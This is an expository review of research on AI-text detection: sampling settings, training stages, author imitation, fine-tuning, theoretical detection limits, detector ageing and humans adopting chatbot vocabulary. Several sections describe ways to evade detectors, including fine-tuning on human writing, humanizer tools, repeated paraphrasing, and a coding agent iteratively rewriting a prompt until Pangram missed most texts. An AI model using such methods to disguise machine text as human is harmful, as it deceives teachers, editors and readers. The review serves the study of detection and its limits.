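| Always the most likely token | 1.5 | 74% |
| Sampling from the top 40 | 6.9 | 0.8% |
| Top-p with p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% |
| Sampling from the whole vocabulary | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Human text | 12.4 | 0.3% |

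A detector based on perplexity could easily catch the text in the first two rows, which is far more predictable than human text. It would be much less useful with top-p at 0.95, where the average perplexity is close to that of human text. Xu's and Anand's teams both sampled with top-p at 0.95 and temperature 1, so the base-model text in their tests was probably also close to human text in perplexity.

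Top-p still leaves a trace that someone with the model can detect. With p set to 0.95, the decoder excludes up to 5% of the probability at each position. If it excludes 3% on average, and people use the excluded tokens as often as the model predicts, a human passage of 300 tokens would contain about nine of them, and the chance of it containing none would be 0.97<sup>300</sup>, about 1 in 9,000. A passage from the model would never contain any. Someone with the same model, the opening text and the sampling settings could therefore recognise its output quite reliably, but a company checking a student's essay has none of those things. The trace also disappears if the decoder samples from the whole vocabulary, though the absurd words then return.

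A detector can also learn to handle different sampling settings. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* tested DivEye on text from Llama-3.1-8B. DivEye caught between 94% and 100% of the texts at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6, and between 93% and 97% at top-p values from 0.1 to 0.95. Each setting had only 50 or 100 texts, so the small differences could be chance. These figures cover only machine texts, so they don't show how many human texts DivEye would have flagged.

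### Which stage of training leaves the mark?

Xu and Anand mainly compare base models with finished tuned models, and these comparisons can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of preference training. Separating them requires text from models at the training stages in between.

Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, compared Llama-7B as a base model, after instruction tuning, and after RLHF. They tested GPTZero and Fast-DetectGPT on responses to everyday instructions and to questions from technical forums. The table shows the AUROC for each comparison, based on 100 human and 100 machine texts.

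| Task | Detector | Base | After instruction tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Answering questions | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Answering questions | GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On the instruction task, each stage seems to make the text easier to detect by about the same amount. On the question task, RLHF made it harder to detect, if anything. With so few texts, a difference of less than about 0.1 between two figures could be chance. The overall rise on the instruction task is too large to be chance, but most of the increases from one stage to the next are borderline.

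Some of the rise may also be due to the length of the answers rather than the training itself. When asked what soil suits a cactus, the base model answered "Sandy soil is suitable for cactus," while the instruction-tuned model wrote two sentences and the RLHF model wrote four. Both detectors generally did better on longer texts, and GPTZero doesn't accept texts under 150 characters.

The human texts for the instruction task were expert answers to biomedical questions, while the models answered everyday requests, so a detector could partly separate human from model text by subject. This makes each figure hard to interpret by itself, but it doesn't explain why the figures rise from one stage to the next, since the human texts stayed the same.

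The "human feedback" on this task also came from language models, which replaced human raters in AlpacaFarm, the research project that produced the models. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote the examples for instruction tuning. The trained model may have become easier to detect because it was imitating other tuned models. Xu and Zubiaga similarly suggest that the model picked up features of machine text from its training data.

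Other tests that compare training stages are inconclusive. DivEye scored close to 100% on Olmo 3 at every stage, which left little room for differences. Anand and colleagues compared the stages only indirectly, by measuring how much of the detectable style they could remove at each one. Instruction tuning stood out in the Tülu models but not in Olmo.

The experiment with ordinary web pages may be the most informative here, although it wasn't designed to compare training stages. Xu and colleagues trained their tuned models further on these pages, which made the output look more human. Instruction tuning also works by next-token prediction, but on example answers to requests. Next-token training therefore doesn't produce a detectable style by itself, and the style depends on the text the model trains on. Instruction examples written by other chatbots are an obvious possible cause of both the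 detectable style and the loss of variety.

That leaves open how much preference training adds. A clean test would tune a base model only on human-written answers, test how detectable its output is, then add preference training and test again with texts of the same length. Until someone does this, the safest description is that post-training makes text easier for current detectors to catch, and that RLHF may contribute. Xu and colleagues leave open whether post-training must have this effect or whether better methods could avoid it.

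### What good base-model prose costs

Text can pass as human without being good. The quality of a base model's text depends heavily on the context, the sampling settings and how many attempts someone is willing to read.

The context has to guide a base model the way instructions guide a chatbot. It shows what kind of document to write and also sets the quality of the writing. A clumsy opening makes a clumsy continuation more likely, because clumsy text is usually followed by more clumsy text.

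Sampling settings that allow little randomness make a base model repeat itself, and settings that allow a lot make it wander or produce nonsense. Tuned models are less sensitive to these settings.

Quality also varies greatly between attempts. In OpenAI's experiment, only 12% of readers recognised GPT-3's most convincing article as machine-written, while 61% recognised its least convincing one. A program picked the articles so that the researchers couldn't choose the best ones. A single impressive passage from a base model can therefore be very misleading.

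Rejecting bad attempts makes a big difference. If one continuation in four is good, the chance that at least one of eight is good is about 90%. But somebody has to read all eight and pick a good one, so the published text reflects that person's taste as well as the model's ability.

Text from base models is still much less fluent and relevant than text from tuned ones. Anand and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score base and tuned continuations of the same openings from 1 to 5. Counting ties as half a win, the tuned text won 94% of comparisons for fluency and 97% for relevance, and its average scores were 1.7 and 2.8 points higher. In a small check with 60 pairs of texts, a human judge also scored the tuned text higher, but only by 0.9 points for fluency and 1.0 for relevance.

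Comparing the models on relevance is somewhat unfair to the base models. Relevance was judged on topic and any required opening words, and the tuned models were given both in their prompts. The base models were given only the opening and perhaps a label. Fluency is a fairer comparison, and the human judge's fluency ratings for the two types of model differed by less than one point on a five-point scale.

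Xu and Zubiaga found an even larger gap in usefulness. On 805 everyday instructions, an automatic judge rated the base model's answer better than GPT-4 Turbo's only 1.1% of the time, compared with 9.4% after instruction tuning and 20.6% after RLHF. Much of this gap comes from the task, since base models aren't trained to follow bare instructions.

For someone who needs a particular text, the difficulty of controlling a base model is probably a bigger problem than its lack of polish. A student with an essay question needs an answer that addresses it, takes a position, uses the set reading and stops at the word limit. The student can steer a base model towards such an answer only by writing an opening that makes it likely, and the model may invent the reading. Getting a usable essay this way could easily take longer than writing one.

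Almost all of this evidence comes from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Dhingra and Pruthi note that leading developers now rarely release their base models, so outsiders can't check how well the largest ones write or how easily a detector could learn to recognise them. Even models released as "base" have often been pretrained on a lot of synthetic text and worked answers, so they may already write a little like chatbots.

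## Can tuned models be prompted or retrained to lose their recognisable style?

Asking a chatbot to imitate a particular writer sometimes hides its usual style from detectors, most often in scientific writing. Fine-tuning the model, or training it further, on chosen texts written by people hides the style much more reliably.

### Imitating an author from five examples

In July 2026, the research institute Epoch AI published the clearest test of whether prompting can remove a model's recognisable style. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022, with five from each of 99 well-known authors, split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then each wrote two passages per author. For the first, the model saw the author's five passages and wrote something new in the same style, on a subject it chose. For the second,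 it got only a short request on the same subject, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". Epoch AI removed titles and headings so that the detectors had to judge the prose.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plain request, missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Imitation, missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
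| Imitated fiction, missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitated blogs, missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitated scientific writing, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

These companies' detectors almost never missed plainly prompted text, which fits their low error rates on ordinary chatbot prose. Imitative text evaded them more often, but they still caught most of it, including about three quarters of the scientific passages.

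Pangram and GPTZero sometimes labelled a text "mixed", which Epoch AI counted as a miss because a model had written every word. Counting "mixed" as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. The lower figures are probably fairer for someone who only wants to know which texts deserve a closer look, since neither detector labelled any human passage "mixed".

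The results for each model within a genre are much less certain, because each comes from only 33 passages. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific passages, more than half of all its misses in the imitation test, but its true miss rate on them could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. GPTZero also did worst on Gemini's scientific writing, missing 36%, while OriginalityAI did worst on GPT-5.5's, missing 39%. The gap between genres is more certain, because Pangram missed 25 of 99 scientific passages but only one of 99 pieces of fiction.

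### Imitating ordinary people

Pretraining data probably includes a lot of writing by well-known authors, which could make them easier to imitate. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) instead tested models on imitating 400 everyday writers of news, emails, forum posts and blogs. Each model got five samples of a person's writing and a summary of what the new text should say.

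GPTZero classified 17% of GPT-4o's imitated emails as human, and less than 1% of its texts in each of the other genres. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 54% for emails and about 20% for the other genres. When the models got the summary but no samples, the figure was below 5% in every genre. Samples therefore helped some models considerably, but increasing the number from two to ten made little difference. All the models wrote at temperature 0, which makes text more predictable, so these figures may underestimate how often imitations can pass as human.

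Wang and colleagues also trained a model to classify whether two texts had the same author. It classified about 95% of GPT-4o's imitations of a journalist's news stories as the journalist's own, but it did the same with 93% of the stories GPT-4o wrote without seeing samples of the journalist's writing. Much of the apparent resemblance must therefore have come from the subject matter. For blogs, where personal style varies more, the figures were 19% with samples and 8% without.

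Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three reviews by each of 100 Amazon customers whose style was unusually consistent, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. They then measured the stylistic distance between the generated reviews and the originals, using a threshold that separates pairs of human reviews by the same author from pairs by different authors.

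Gemini 3 Pro passed this test 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 2.5% of the time, and the other four models passed between 0 and 1.5% of the time. Much of Gemini's success came from copying. With a simple prompt, its 200 reviews contained 743 exact sentence matches with the customers' reviews, nearly four per review. The 100 customers' reviews had only 58 such matches with one another. Telling Gemini not to copy only reduced the matches to 690.

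Customers with the most consistent styles were easier to imitate, but those with the most distinctive styles were not. More elaborate style instructions made little difference for most models but made Grok 4.1 Fast clearly worse.

### Fine-tuning on one author's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* compares prompting with fine-tuning. Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative writing programmes competed with chatbots to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Haruki Murakami. Writers and chatbots got the same prompt, which included 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and details of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro first worked from this prompt alone.

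The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works as e-books and cut them into short excerpts. GPT-4o described what happened in each excerpt, and the researchers trained the copy to turn the description back into the author's words. They kept the passages that the human writers had to emulate out of the training data, and the new passages shared little wording with those passages.

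The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by a machine, without knowing which was which. In one task they chose the passage that better captured the author's style, and in another they chose the better-written passage.

| How often readers chose the machine passage | Prompted, style | Prompted, quality | Fine-tuned, style | Fine-tuned, quality |
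|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

The paper mostly reports these results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. If readers choose the machine passage with probability p, the odds ratio it uses is (p / (1 − p))<sup>2</sup>. Its figure of 8.16 for the trained writers' judgments of style means that they chose the machine passage 74% of the time, not eight times as often as the human one. The table's percentages for prompted models come from reversing this formula. The trained writers only modestly preferred the quality of the fine-tuned passages, with a margin of error from about 52% to 63%.

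*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases when the models were prompted, and the machine passage in 62% when the models were fine-tuned. Three experts judged each pair, so these figures may reflect majority verdicts rather than individual choices. If three people each independently choose the human passage 73% of the time, the majority will choose it about 82% of the time.

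Fine-tuning changed the detectors' verdicts even more than the readers' preferences. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, while GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Pangram's 3% is one passage out of 30, so its true rate for fine-tuned passages could be as high as about 17%. The comparison is also slightly uneven, since the prompted passages came from three models and covered 20 more authors, but neither problem could explain such a large drop.

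The readers never had to say who wrote each passage, and they could prefer one without thinking a person wrote it. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the trained writers and told them which passages were machine-written, many said they no longer felt able to tell good AI writing from human writing. A blind test would be better evidence than those impressions.

The trained writers seem to have changed their minds partly because fine-tuning removed clichés. Among the prompted passages, they tended to dislike the ones that Pangram was surest about. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that link before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards. Most of the link remains unexplained, so clichés were only part of what bothered them.

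### Fine-tuning on tweets

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, asked readers to identify the author. They had GPT-4o write tweets on divisive topics such as Brexit and climate change, before and after fine-tuning it on 2,000 human tweets about random subjects. They call the version before fine-tuning the "base" model, but it is the ordinary GPT-4o, which was already tuned.

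In a study with 250 participants, readers correctly classified 61.2% of tweets when the machine-written ones came from ordinary GPT-4o, and 53.9% when they came from the fine-tuned version. Guessing would give about 50%. Low accuracy is unsurprising with such short texts, even for ordinary GPT-4o, but fine-tuning removed most of the readers' advantage over guessing.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o used far more emojis than people did, wrote longer tweets, and used more contractions. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated all three differences, but it overcorrected the model's use of hashtags, from more than people used to fewer.

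Dawkins and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompting a model to write variations on a human tweet included in the prompt. The table shows accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine tweets. Unlike GPTZero, one detector had been trained on tweets made the same way as the test tweets.

| How GPT-4o wrote the tweets | Detector trained on such tweets | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| From a topic and an opinion | 99.9% | 94.5% |
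| From a human tweet | 86.7% | 62.3% |
| From a topic and an opinion, after fine-tuning | 71.6% | 49.4% |

GPTZero did no better than chance on the fine-tuned tweets, but the detector trained on them was right 71.6% of the time, so even a single tweet still carried some trace of the model. That accuracy is far too low for accusing anyone, though it might help an investigator who has hundreds of posts from the same account.

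A detector needs the right training text to pick up that trace. Training on ordinary GPT-4o's tweets gave only 50.5% accuracy on tweets from the fine-tuned model, compared with 72% when the detector was trained on that model's own tweets. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that even tweets from closely related fine-tuned models are a poor substitute. This fits their results for small Llama models, where accuracy fell from 86% to 78% in one case. For GPT-4o, however, training on tweets from a version fine-tuned on 800 examples gave 69%, so knowing roughly how the model had been fine-tuned helped much more than knowing only which chatbot it was based on.

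### Why training changes more than a prompt does

A prompt works best on features that a model can easily identify and follow, such as subject, narrator, amount of slang or sentence length. Prose also involves thousands of smaller choices that nobody thinks to mention, such as whether to write "because" or "as", or whether to end a sentence with another participial clause. Five samples contain some evidence about those choices, but a model that was trained to write one way throughout post-training may well keep writing that way.

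Fine-tuning on human text changes those small choices directly. At every token, it makes the word the person chose a little more likely and the alternatives less likely. If the model gives "underscores" the highest probability but the person wrote "shows", training shifts some of that probability to "shows", and it makes many thousands of similar corrections. This probably explains why further training on ordinary web pages restored much of the human look of the text from Xu and colleagues' tuned models.

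The Amazon reviews support this explanation. Each model imitated 100 different people, but its reviews mostly kept the model's own style. A classifier that used only words and pairs of words could identify a review's author, either a person or one of the six models, with 87% accuracy. The most useful features were ordinary words such as "it's", "don't" and "The". But the list of useful words includes "it's" and "don't" twice, presumably once with a straight apostrophe and once with a curly one, so the classifier may have relied partly on typography rather than style.

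A chatbot's style may be strong but not deeply built in, since a little training seems to be enough to displace it. GPT-4o's output was almost as hard to detect after fine-tuning on 800 tweets (72.3% accuracy for the trained detector) as after fine-tuning on 2,000 (71.6%). In the literary experiment, authors with more published text didn't get better imitations, and training a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author.

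Like fine-tuning, a prompt changes the probability of every word that follows, so the two methods differ in degree. Adding a human example to the prompt cut GPTZero's accuracy on tweets from 94.5% to 62.3%. A tweet is so short that a variation on a human one can keep much of its wording. For a 450-word story, the model has to generate much more of the wording itself, and Pangram still detected 97% of the literary passages produced from a prompt with 20 excerpts.

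Commercial tools that rewrite chatbot text to escape detection vary widely in how well they work. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested 11 of them against seven detectors. The detectors' average estimate of the probability that a text was human-written ranged from 0.13 for one tool to 0.96 for another.

### Why scientific writing is harder

Each detector missed about a quarter of the imitated scientific passages, a larger share than it missed of the imitated fiction. That difference would be unexpected if prompting left most small word choices alone. Genre alone can't explain it, because the detectors caught nearly all the scientific passages that came from a plain request.

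One likely reason is that human scientific prose is already dense, impersonal and full of nominalisations, much like a chatbot's default style, so a model has to give up fewer of its habits to imitate a physicist than to imitate a novelist. A detector also can't treat those habits as signs of AI in scientific writing without flagging real physicists, and Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 165 human scientific passages.

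The examples may also supply more of the wording for scientific writing than for fiction. Five passages by one scientist contain the technical terms and stock phrases of a narrow field, and a new passage on a related subject can reuse them without looking odd. Fiction has fewer reusable phrases.

Copying could explain some of Gemini's results. If Gemini 3.1 Pro copied sentences from its examples, as Gemini 3 Pro did with the Amazon reviews, then the detectors were partly correct to label its text human. Epoch AI doesn't mention checking for this. OriginalityAI missed 39% of GPT-5.5's scientific passages, but copying is a less convincing explanation there because the earlier GPT-5.2 copied hardly anything from the reviews.

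Research abstracts provide some evidence that human and machine styles are close together in science. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), detectors flagged none of a set of human abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After a model lightly edited the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. A model had changed the text, so these flags aren't simply mistakes. But if such a light edit can change how an abstract is classified, a good set of examples may be enough to make a model's writing look human.

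## Must detection fail as models improve?

Detection would have to fail if models wrote exactly as people do, but today's chatbots are a long way from that. A detector trained on a chatbot's output can still recognise that output almost perfectly. The worst recent failures were on text from new models whose output was missing from the detector's training data.

### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to any detector, including ones nobody has built yet. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. Let H(x) be the probability that a human author writes the text x, and M(x) the probability that the model writes it. Then

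TV = ½ Σ<sub>x</sub> |H(x) − M(x)|

where the sum covers every possible text. TV is 0 if people and the model write every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

Suppose there were only four possible texts.

| Text | Human probability | Machine probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| B | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| C | 9% | 30% | 21 points |
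| D | 1% | 50% | 49 points |

The differences add up to 140 points, and TV is half of that, 0.70. The best possible detector attributes each text to the source more likely to write it, so it calls A and B human and C and D machine-written. It is wrong for 10% of human texts and 20% of machine texts, an average of 15%. Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* that when human and machine texts are equally common, the smallest possible average error is always (1 − TV)/2. No detector can do better, because the text contains no further information about who wrote it.

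TV also limits how much a detector can catch. The share of machine texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. Applying this at every false positive rate gives the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the highest possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. If TV is 0.9, it is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995. Even with TV at 0.9, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would miss at least 9% of machine texts. With TV at 0.2, it would miss at least 79%.

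By the same rule, a detector's results set a minimum for how far apart two kinds of text are. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Pangram 4.1 and the chatbot Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts in 24 public collections, with a false positive rate of about 0.01% on English human texts. TV for those collections must therefore have been at least about 0.97.

### More samples

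A small TV makes a single text hard to classify, but someone may have many texts from the same source. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues proved in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that detection becomes reliable with enough independent samples, as long as TV is above zero.

Suppose 60% of a model's posts have some feature, 40% of people's posts have it, and nothing else distinguishes them. Then TV is 0.2. Anyone judging an account can guess "model" if more than half of its posts have the feature. The last column shows the same calculation with 55% and 45%, which makes TV 0.1.

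| Posts from the account | Correct, TV = 0.2 | Correct, TV = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 25 | 85% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 84% |
| 401 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Halving TV means that the judge needs about four times as many posts, because the number required grows with 1/TV².

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried this with a simple word-counting classifier. Its AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two. That jump is suspiciously large, because a second independent text should have raised the AUROC to only about 0.81 if the classifier's scores followed normal distributions. The researchers made the pairs by recombining passages, so the same passage may have appeared in both training and test pairs.

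The proof helps most with social media accounts, which can have hundreds of posts. A teacher usually has one essay, and its sentences depend on each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent samples would. Schnell points out that a longer text can't make the best possible detector worse, but it isn't guaranteed to bring the detector's error down to zero. If a model wrote one essay in five in an obvious chatbot style and the other four exactly as a person would, reading further into one of those four would never help, but collecting more essays from the same source would.

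More samples can also increase confidence in a wrong verdict. Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human writing, since a novelist, a schoolchild and a scientist working in a second language write differently. If one person uses the feature in 60% of their posts, the majority rule will mistake them for a model 98% of the time after 101 posts. The calculation assumes that the judge knows how this particular person would write.

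### Do better models write more like people?

The limit implies that detection will get harder only if better models produce text closer to human text. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that they do, and support this with two small experiments. In one, larger neural networks matched an artificial language more closely on sequences of three tokens. In the other, text from larger versions of GPT-2 seemed closer to the web pages they were trained on.

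The GPT-2 result is weaker than it looks because its TV estimates are only minimums. Estimating TV over all possible texts is impractical, so the researchers sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequence of groups. Merging words this way can hide differences but not create them, so the true TV may not have fallen even though the estimates did.

The assumption that models write more like people as they improve is reasonable for base models, because pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its training text. Post-training has a different goal, and a model can do well at it while using some phrases far more often than people do. More capable models have sometimes moved further from human writing. For example, GPT-6-sol overused "rather than", although the less capable GPT-4o did not.

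*LLMTrace* (2025) found no sign that newer models are inherently harder to detect. Across 29 models, one detector's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.11 for each year later a model was released. A second detector showed no clear trend. The most likely explanation for the rise is that the detectors' training data contained little text from the older, smaller models.

The limit also applies to models deliberately trained to imitate people. But when a detector misses a text, that doesn't prove the limit has been reached. GPTZero did no better than chance on tweets from Dawkins and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o, while a detector trained on such tweets was right 71.6% of the time. By Schnell's formula, that accuracy means TV was still at least 0.43.

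Paraphrasing can mislead a detector in the same way. Sadasivan and colleagues had a second model reword machine-written news articles, up to five times in succession, and DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.252. At an AUROC that far below 0.5, DetectGPT usually rated human articles as more machine-like than the paraphrased ones. Reversing its scores would have given an AUROC of about 0.75, so there was still a measurable difference between the human and paraphrased articles.

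### A forecast from March 2025

In March 2025, the writer Gwern Branwen predicted that prose from the best models would become much harder to detect during that year. He thought chatbots had a recognisable style because developers had neglected the problem. The much weaker GPT-3 didn't write that way, so a lack of ability couldn't be the reason. He also pointed out that the evidence for easy detection came from chatbots released in 2024, and believed OpenAI and Google had since begun to improve their models' prose.

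The forecast was wrong for plain output and the best detectors. In Epoch AI's test in July 2026, commercial detectors caught almost all of the passages that current chatbots wrote from a simple request. The chatbots also still have distinct styles. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name the company behind machine-written stories, news articles and opinion pieces, without giving it a list of candidates. It named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, including two models released after it.

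In its explanations, Opus 5.5 associated GPT with hedged claims and aphorisms, Claude with quiet endings and spaced dashes, and Gemini with stacked adjectives and common default names for invented people. The experiment used only machine-written texts, so it doesn't test whether Opus 5.5 could tell them from human writing. But it shows that the companies' models had not converged on neutral prose.

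Gwern was closer to right about free detectors. Binoculars, for example, did much worse on text from late-2025 chatbots than on text from the original ChatGPT. His claim about ability has also held up well, since fine-tuning GPT-4o on one author's books almost completely hid the model's usual style from Pangram. That doesn't prove developers had simply neglected style, because they may have liked the chatbot style or found that users did.

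Commercial detectors needed frequent updates to keep up with new models. Pangram had trouble detecting GPT-5.4 from the model's release on 5 March 2026. In its own tests at the time, Pangram caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. Ren and colleagues found a much lower rate, and nobody has explained the difference, although the prompts and text length may have contributed. On 13 May, Pangram released version 3.3 to catch more text from recent chatbots, and two smaller updates followed within a week. Ren and colleagues then found that detection of GPT-5.4 had improved substantially. Anyone who relied on a "human" verdict from Pangram in the two months before version 3.3 may have been misled.

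### How detectors age

Nakajima and Mizuno measured this ageing in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018. Each version reduced the abstract to key points and then expanded those into a new abstract. The researchers trained detectors on rewrites from different versions and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

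| Detector's training text | Tested on | Rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| The same version | Each of the 23 versions | 99.9% (median) |
| Only the company's earlier versions | 18 of 20 later versions | at least 85% |
| Only OpenAI's earlier versions | GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| Only Meta's earlier versions | Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 only | GPT-5 and later versions | at most 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 only | Qwen3.8 | 86% |
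| Any one of three GPT-5.6 versions | GPT-4 | at most 0.2% |

The first row matters most for the argument in principle. Even for Muse-Glimmer, a detector trained on the model's own text caught 97.4% of the rewrites. That detector would also have failed if newer models had become indistinguishable from people. Machine text still differed from human text, but the older detectors relied on the wrong differences.

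Detection kept working on most new releases but collapsed on two, rather than fading steadily with a model's age. Those two versions also differed most in vocabulary from the company's earlier models. Across all pairs of versions, the difference in word frequencies had a correlation of −0.85 with how well detection carried over. A company could therefore get an early warning by comparing a new model's vocabulary with that of older models before training anything.

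To cover every version at once, the researchers ran all 23 detectors together and flagged an abstract if any one of them did. This caught almost every rewrite but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all the versions wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram 3.3.2, which showed a similar trade-off. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but its miss rate on AI rewrites ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. The miss rate was not clearly related to the models' release dates. Because the rewrites were based on human abstracts, they are harder to detect than text a chatbot writes from a one-line request.

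### Learning from unlabelled text

Retraining takes time because a company must first collect text from the new model. Ren and colleagues tried to shorten the delay by training a detector on the same unlabelled texts it has to classify. One version of the method starts with known human writing and searches for a rule that classifies all of it as human while flagging as much of the unlabelled batch as possible. If many people use the same chatbot, their texts share patterns that the known human writing lacks, so the rule can pick out a style that is new to the detector.

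Ren and colleagues had the coding agent Claude Code repeatedly revise a rewriting prompt to fool the detector Pangram. The share of machine-written abstracts that Pangram caught fell from 96% to 27%. After three rounds of attacks on the researchers' own detectors, an ordinary classifier caught 49% of machine-written sentences, while the adaptive one caught 99%.

The adaptive detector had a balanced accuracy of 94.4%, which is the average of its accuracy on human and machine text. It must therefore have wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences. A whole essay contains more evidence than a sentence, but that error rate is too high to justify accusing a student. The method also needs a large batch of similar texts, so it suits a journal or a university better than a teacher with one suspicious essay.

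### Machine text in pretraining data

Base models no longer learn only from human writing, because machine-written text is now common on the web and some developers deliberately add synthetic text to pretraining data. A model trained to match this mixture will not match human writing, however much it improves.

Suppose a fifth of the pretraining text is chatbot prose that people would never write, and a base model reproduces the whole mixture perfectly. The total variation distance between its text and human text is then 0.2. Detection would be poor, with an AUROC of at most 0.68, but still possible with enough samples. A prompt could also change the proportion of chatbot prose, because a human-sounding opening makes a human-sounding continuation more likely.

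This also makes "base model" a less useful category. The base models that detectors usually miss, such as Llama-3-8B, were trained when the web contained much less chatbot prose. If newer ones already write a little like chatbots, current detectors should have a lower false negative rate on them. The false positive rate won't change directly, because human writing stays the same, but it could rise if companies retrain their detectors to catch base-model text that closely resembles human text.

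That reasoning still needs a direct test. The closest evidence comes from models that seem to have learned from another company's chatbot, a process called distillation. In Desai and colleagues' experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot as the maker of 93% of texts from Kimi K2.5 and 77% from Kimi K2.6, but it attributed at least 89% of texts from the next release, Kimi K3, to Claude. Detectors sometimes guess a familiar company when they don't recognise a model, but they also found Claude's dry wit and spaced dashes far more often in Kimi K3's texts than in those from earlier Kimi models. This fits Anthropic's report that Moonshot had distilled Claude, though it can't show at which stage of training Kimi K3 picked up the style.

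If chatbot prose spreads from model to model this way, a detector that knows one model's habits may recognise several others without retraining.

### People who write more like chatbots

The gap can also narrow because human writing changes. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. After ChatGPT's release, the complexity of writing varied less from text to text in Reddit stories, local news and computer science papers.

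This is weak evidence that people have changed how they write unaided, because the collections include text that chatbots wrote or edited. The decline in computer science papers also began before ChatGPT, although it became steeper afterwards. The study's most striking figure, a 21 to 50% drop in variation, comes from a separate experiment in which chatbots rewrote human texts.

*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) supports the idea that the trend began before chatbots. It tested how well classifiers could identify the native language of people who wrote academic papers in English. The classifiers' scores fell by 10 to 12 points over the years studied, with the biggest drop around 2016, as neural machine translation spread. The further drop after chatbots arrived was small enough to be chance.

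Speech is better evidence, since people rarely have a chatbot edit what they say in conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined 737,083 hours of podcasts screened for unscripted speech. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, a short conversation with a chatbot also led participants to use its words afterwards.

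A good classifier will still work if people borrow a few words from AI text, but it would make more errors if human writing became much more like machine writing. Suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for human texts and 4 for machine texts. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of about 5%. If the human average rises to 0.5 and the threshold stays the same, the false positive rate rises to 3.4%. Raising the threshold can bring that rate back to 1%, but the detector will then miss 12% of machine texts.

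In *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, Mezeklieva (2026) studies writers who reportedly avoid words that readers now associate with chatbots. Avoiding these words should make these writers less likely to be falsely accused of using AI, but it could make people who still use them look more suspicious by comparison.

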